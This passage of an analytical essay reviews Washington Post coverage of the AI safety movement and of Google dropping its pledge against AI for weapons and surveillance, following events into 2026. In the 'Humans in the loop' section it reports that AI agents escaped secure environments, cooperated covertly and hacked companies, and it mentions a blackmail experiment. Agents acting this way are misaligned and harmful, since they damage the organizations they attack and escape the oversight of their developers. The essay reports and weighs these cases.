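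Tiku also describes an old message by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. It is somewhat relevant to the story, because the Stanford group stopped giving away his book *Superintelligence* after reading the message. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, saw the message as Bostrom's failure and not the movement's. The passage belongs in a portrait of the movement, but it has no bearing on whether the book's argument is right. Similarly, the 2022 story's account of Lemoine's religious upbringing has no bearing on whether he was right.

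Similarly, Tiku notes that the wife and brother-in-law of Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, co-founded Anthropic. Readers of a story about the money behind AI safety should know this. But, as a forum reader complained, she attaches it to his account of why the foundation turned to AI risk in 2016, when Anthropic did not yet exist.

The critics Tiku chose mostly object to the movement's influence, its culture or its effect on other causes. The story names Hinton and Bengio, eminent researchers who had taken up the warning, but doesn't present their arguments. Edwards gives the only quoted argument that an AI takeover would fail. The story discloses that he had received Open Philanthropy grants, which evidently had not bought his agreement.

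The tone changes by the end of the article. Luby finds the arguments persuasive and has rearranged his lessons to show students the imminent risks. Edwards still considers climate change the bigger threat, but ChatGPT has convinced him there should be room to think about AI safety. He says a postdoctoral fellow will teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class". Forum readers disagreed about the overall effect. One found the story acceptable and even "pretty supportive", while another put it about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive and listed its loaded words. The second reader was closer to the mark, although the ending is a real concession to the students, and anyone who stopped reading halfway would miss it.

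### Did extinction fears distract from present harms?

Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, appears in Tiku's story only to explain how the movement spread its ideas. Four months later, Ahmed's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) developed an objection Timnit Gebru had made in one sentence. Ahmed asked whether AI safety might crowd out other ways of thinking about AI. Donors had paid for career advice, forecasting, research and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million, so even newcomers with no interest in EA had to pass through institutions EA had shaped.

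Ahmed also looked at policy. A coalition of Chinese and American organizations and individuals had proposed that companies spend up to 30% of their research budgets on AI safety, and she feared that problems such as discriminatory hiring tools would then seem less urgent. The White House's 2023 executive order invoked the Defense Production Act, a law with real force, in connection with the most general AI models. It was vaguer on known social harms, calling for "standards" and "guidelines". This contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the rules on discrimination would have been firmer if nobody had mentioned extinction. Her own outline of AI safety research includes privacy and algorithmic bias, so some of that money might have gone to the problems she cared about.

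Open Philanthropy replied by comparing AI to climate change, where worry about catastrophic sea-level rise does not distract people from today's storms. Cutting emissions helps with both of those problems, so the comparison holds for AI only where the near and distant harms also have the same remedy.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) have since tested one version of the claim directly, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case.

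That is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, legislatures and foundations, which do have limited space, time and money, and Gebru and Ahmed were mainly concerned with institutions. When Lennard repeated the charge in September 2026, she was criticizing technology executives and the attention they command, which a survey of headline readers cannot measure. The charge remains plausible for some institutions, but nobody has demonstrated it.

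### Humans in the loop

Edwards forecast that people would stay in the loop for 20 or 30 years in response to the idea that AI might seize all the computers it needed to end humanity. Even the shorter period has more than 16 years left, so the forecast cannot have come true yet, but there could already be evidence against it.

If "in the loop" means that a person approves each important step, many companies have already given that up by letting AI agents work for hours on their own. If it means that people can notice what a system is doing and stop it, the record is mixed. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic that had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The OpenAI agents had been communicating and collaborating before their July attack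 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Breaking into a few companies is very far from controlling every computer needed to end humanity, so Edwards's conclusion still stands. But his reason for it is now much weaker, because companies have a strong commercial motive to remove human involvement.

### The influencers of April 2026

Tiku returned to the movement in April 2026, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). It was set in Berkeley, where video creators were finishing an eight-week fellowship that required 60% of their output to cover AI's effects on society. Safety groups had spent a decade persuading elite institutions and were now trying to reach the general public. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but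 one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

The story also shows how the effort could become sensationalist. The YouTuber Drew Spartz said that his video about the blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

In some respects this piece is fairer than the one from 2023. Tiku writes that donors spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions, which accurately describes where the money went. She also reports that the resulting pipeline of talent had found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, which had been Open Philanthropy's plan in 2023. The critics in her story now include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who fears that many safety advocates are too close to the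 AI companies. The story discloses that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

But extinction is still "a more theoretical topic", and one sceptical claim has become broader. In 2023 Tiku wrote that "critics" called the movement unscientific. In 2026 she wrote that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. She cites no survey and quotes none of these experts. The word "imminent" makes the sentence easier to defend, because a researcher could reject an immediate danger and still worry about the next ten years. A hurried reader would probably think most experts dismissed the whole subject.

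### September 2026

In the 2023 story, Mukobi thought AI risk could be a dinner-table topic by the end of that year, like climate change or the war in Ukraine. He was right about the direction but nearly three years early. In Tiku's April 2026 story, the head of ControlAI still complained of a "massive awareness gap", and research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI.

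On Monday 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) wrote that the post got 159 million views within days and that everyone was now talking about existential risk, formerly a "fringe obsession". Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, conceded that AI companies are flawed messengers, since people can reasonably suspect them of marketing or of seeking favorable regulation.

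Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread more widely than earlier ones. One likely reason is that colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, quoted the post to criticize it. Paul Christiano, who according to Chivers had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, warned that "most people could die" and joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

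In 2023, Ahmed had described the fear as concerning a future hundreds of years away. Whether or not Hubinger's number is right, it concerns people alive today, so caring about it doesn't require longtermism.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction, which insiders call "p(doom)". Tiku had explained the term to Post readers three years earlier, as a number that students adjusted in their reading groups. Her story's greatest success was treating this small subculture as important before most of the public had heard of it.

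The reaction soon reached Washington. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. By 12 September, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

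Resignations and public alarm can't establish how large the danger is. Hubinger's 10% estimate is a personal judgment that can't be checked against past cases, because there is no record of AI causing an extinction.

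## The 2025 story on Google's pledge about weapons and surveillance

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze surveillance drone footage to help find targets. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract. The data company Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

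On 7 June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles. Google called them "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, and listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. If there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
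2. Weapons, and other technologies with a "principal purpose or implementation" of causing or directly facilitating injury to people.
3. Surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These rules were narrower than they sound. They clearly excluded a missile guidance system, but not software that schedules fuel deliveries. Maven was somewhere in between, because the labels it put on video didn't injure anyone themselves, but could be said to directly help an officer who used them to pick a target. The surveillance rule was even looser, because Google didn't name the norms it had in mind. Fortune (2018) complained about both points.

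The 2018 text also allowed plenty of military work. Google said it would continue with cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would actively look for more. The Associated Press, in a story CBS News ran as *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, noted that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to the rules.

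### What the Post reported in February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Tiku and De Vynck reported that Google had removed the whole list of exclusions. As proof, they used an Internet Archive copy of the page, which still had the list on 30 January. Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots. The archived page was better evidence because any reader could look it up.

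Google gave its explanation in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post is mostly about an annual progress report and a safety framework, and only reaches the principles in its second half. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that the G7 and several democracies had since published their own guidance. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security".

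They never mentioned weapons or surveillance, or explained why the exclusions needed to be removed. Tiku and De Vynck summarized the argument in the blog post as a need for companies in democratic countries "to serve government and national security clients". That is a fair inference, but it is franker than anything in the post. When the reporters asked Google about its policies on weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions and referred them to the post.

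Several outlets, including Bloomberg and Wired, reported the news the same day. TechCrunch credited Bloomberg with noticing the change first, while Quartz credited the Post. Who was first hardly matters, because Google had made the change on a public page and published a blog post about it. The Post's story was valuable because it was accurate and gave readers the background.

The longer copy of the story gives useful context. Tiku and De Vynck recalled a 2015 interview in which Hassabis said that Google had bought DeepMind on the condition that nobody would ever use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. They listed the defense partnerships that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in late 2024. They also mentioned the Post's finding that Google gave the Israeli military more access to its AI tools after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The pledge was still in force then, which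 matters for judging what its removal changed.

### The missing qualifiers and the Trump connection

The Post's headline, "Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance", leaves out both qualifiers. Headlines have to be short, and CBS had simplified the pledge in the same way in 2018. But the article leaves them out too, listing the excluded applications simply as weapons and surveillance. Quartz quoted both rules in full, and AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quoted the phrase about international norms. The Post article needed one more sentence to explain the qualifiers. Without it, a reader would reasonably have concluded that Google had once promised to avoid all surveillance, which it never did.

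The omission doesn't affect the main fact, since Google removed the qualified promises along with the rest of the list, but it makes the change look larger than it was. The change was also smaller because two of the four exclusions survived in a weaker form. Google still promised to weigh benefits against risks, and to use human oversight to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. It removed the rules on weapons and surveillance completely. Tiku and De Vynck reported the promise about international law, but not the one about benefits and risks.

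Otherwise the story treats Google fairly. It quotes three full sentences of Hassabis and Manyika's argument and balances support and criticism from outside experts. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who used to work at the Pentagon, said the new policy made sense. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who teaches at the University of California at San Diego, said it was a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises".

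AFP put more weight on politics. The version in Fortune had "just weeks into the Trump presidency" in its headline, and its second paragraph said Pichai had attended the inauguration. Tiku and De Vynck made the same connection further down in their story, where they mentioned Google's donation to the inauguration and described the change as in line with the views of Elon Musk, then Trump's top adviser. The timing is suggestive, but none of this is evidence of motive. The Post also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their defense deals before Trump took office, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed the American industry only a week before the change, which gave readers grounds to doubt the political explanation.

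### Should a company put limits in writing?

The best argument for Google's change is that democracies have enemies and will use AI in their armed forces whether or not Google supplies it. When Google withdrew from Maven, for example, the program continued with a company that had fewer reservations. If the most capable and careful developers refuse military work, soldiers get worse tools, which may kill more civilians. It is also odd for a company's executives to decide what an elected government may do in its own defense.

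The counterargument is that a written limit is most useful when a government is pressing a company to give way. Without one, executives must privately come up with a reason to refuse while a large customer waits. A public rule gives them that reason in advance and gives employees a commitment to hold them to. The law is a weak substitute. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the defense secretary (Warren 2026) that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Legal experts also say the government may buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI.

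Irani's remark is a problem for both sides. A pledge that a company can easily delete gives little protection, so the pledge's defenders may be overrating what was lost. But if the pledge was worthless, it is hard to see what Google gained by removing it.

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes without explicit restrictions, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk". Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were preparing to move all classified work off its models. So a company can keep a written limit under pressure, but the consequences are serious, and the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers.

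### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, five months after the Post's story, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four contracts provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal chatbot service that initially ran on Google's Gemini models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

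The most contentious agreement came on 27 April 2026, when Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. A Pentagon official and a Google spokesperson confirmed the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On 1 May, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) named Google among eight companies supplying AI to these networks for "lawful operational use".

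The public has not seen Google's classified contract and knows its terms mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Reuters summarized the report in The Jerusalem Post but said it could not verify it. The contract reportedly permits use for "any lawful government purpose", but the Pentagon should not use the system for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and the choice of targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

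The clause on weapons is a much weaker limit than the one in the 2018 principles, which said Google would not build technology whose main use was to help injure people. Under the reported contract, an officer may use Gemini to select targets if a person exercises "appropriate" oversight, and the government seems free to decide what is appropriate. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

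Google has still turned some work down. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but according to Tom's Hardware, internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review. This is the best evidence that the company kept some limits after it stopped publishing them. The public learned of this one only through a leak, which is a drawback of leaving limits unpublished.

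### Protests and resignations

On the day Google signed the classified deal, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse it. More than 600 people had signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that the total had reached about a thousand. That is roughly a quarter of the number who signed the Maven letter. This time Google went ahead, and management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

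The smaller number doesn't necessarily mean fewer employees object. The same researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it to them. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used for organizing in 2018, and that layoffs had weakened their bargaining position. Google also had less reason to give way than in 2018, when it could drop Maven and lose one contract. By 2026 most of its competitors had accepted similar terms.

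Alex Turner, a research scientist who had spent months trying to stop the deal, published his reasons for leaving on 15 July. Andreas Kirsch resigned in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left on 20 October. Liguori objected to Google's work for the Israeli military as well as the Pentagon. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the April deal became public. The BBC found other staff who had left or were leaving but gave no total. Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI Principles, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

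That answer means much less than it would have in 2018, because the principles no longer exclude anything by name. Turner also reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". If Hassabis was comparing them with the 2018 text, the archived page shows he was wrong. He may have meant that Google had not rewritten them again since February 2025, or that its underlying values were the same. Turner is a critic of the deal and the only source for the remark, so it would be unfair to rely heavily on it.

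### Did removing the pledge cause the military work?

Google removed its limits on weapons and surveillance, and its military work then grew. The evidence is mixed on whether the removal caused the growth.

Google was already a substantial defense supplier while the pledge was in force. In December 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing contract, according to The Next Web. It also had a cloud contract with the Israeli government and gave Israel's military more AI tools during the war in Gaza. In May 2025 Google Cloud said it had authorization to handle secret military data, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Such authorization takes a long time to prepare for, so Google had probably started preparing before it rewrote the principles. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave three other AI companies contracts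 of the same size as Google's, which suggests that the main cause was the Pentagon's own demand for AI.

The 2018 rules would have let Google sell the Pentagon cloud storage, translation and even a general-purpose chatbot. The April 2026 contract would have been hard to reconcile with those rules because it allows any lawful use, including target selection under human oversight. If the pledge had still been on its website, Google would have had to break it, delete it during a public fight, or ask for better terms. Most likely, Google had decided to pursue military business, and that decision led to both the pledge's removal and the contracts. Removing the pledge early made the most permissive contract easier to sign.

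Margaret Mitchell, one of the sceptics in the 2022 story, made a stronger prediction on the day of the change. She told Bloomberg that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". The terms of the classified deal do not rule that out, but nobody outside the government can say whether it has happened. Google says its work for government agencies includes logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. The Pentagon has published numbers of users and prompts, but little about what the prompts were for. Warren asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets "at any stage", and requested the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July 2026. The Intercept was still waiting for Google's classified contract in September.

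A Google researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. That makes one kind of autonomous weapon unlikely for now, but an analyst could still use Gemini over a network to draw up a list of targets. Google may not know whether this happens. The employees who wrote to Pichai argued that the company cannot monitor its models on isolated classified networks, which leaves "trust us" as the only safeguard, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.
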